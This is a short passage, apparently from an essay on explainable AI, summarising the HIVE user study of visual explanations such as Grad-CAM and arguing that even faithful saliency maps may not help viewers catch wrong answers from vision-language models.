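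In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants, using image classifiers rather than VQA models. The explanations made people trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which were right.

All three studies predate today's vision-language models, but better maps might not change the outcome. A completely faithful map can highlight the kitchen clock whether the answer is right or wrong, so the viewer has to read the clock to catch a mistake.
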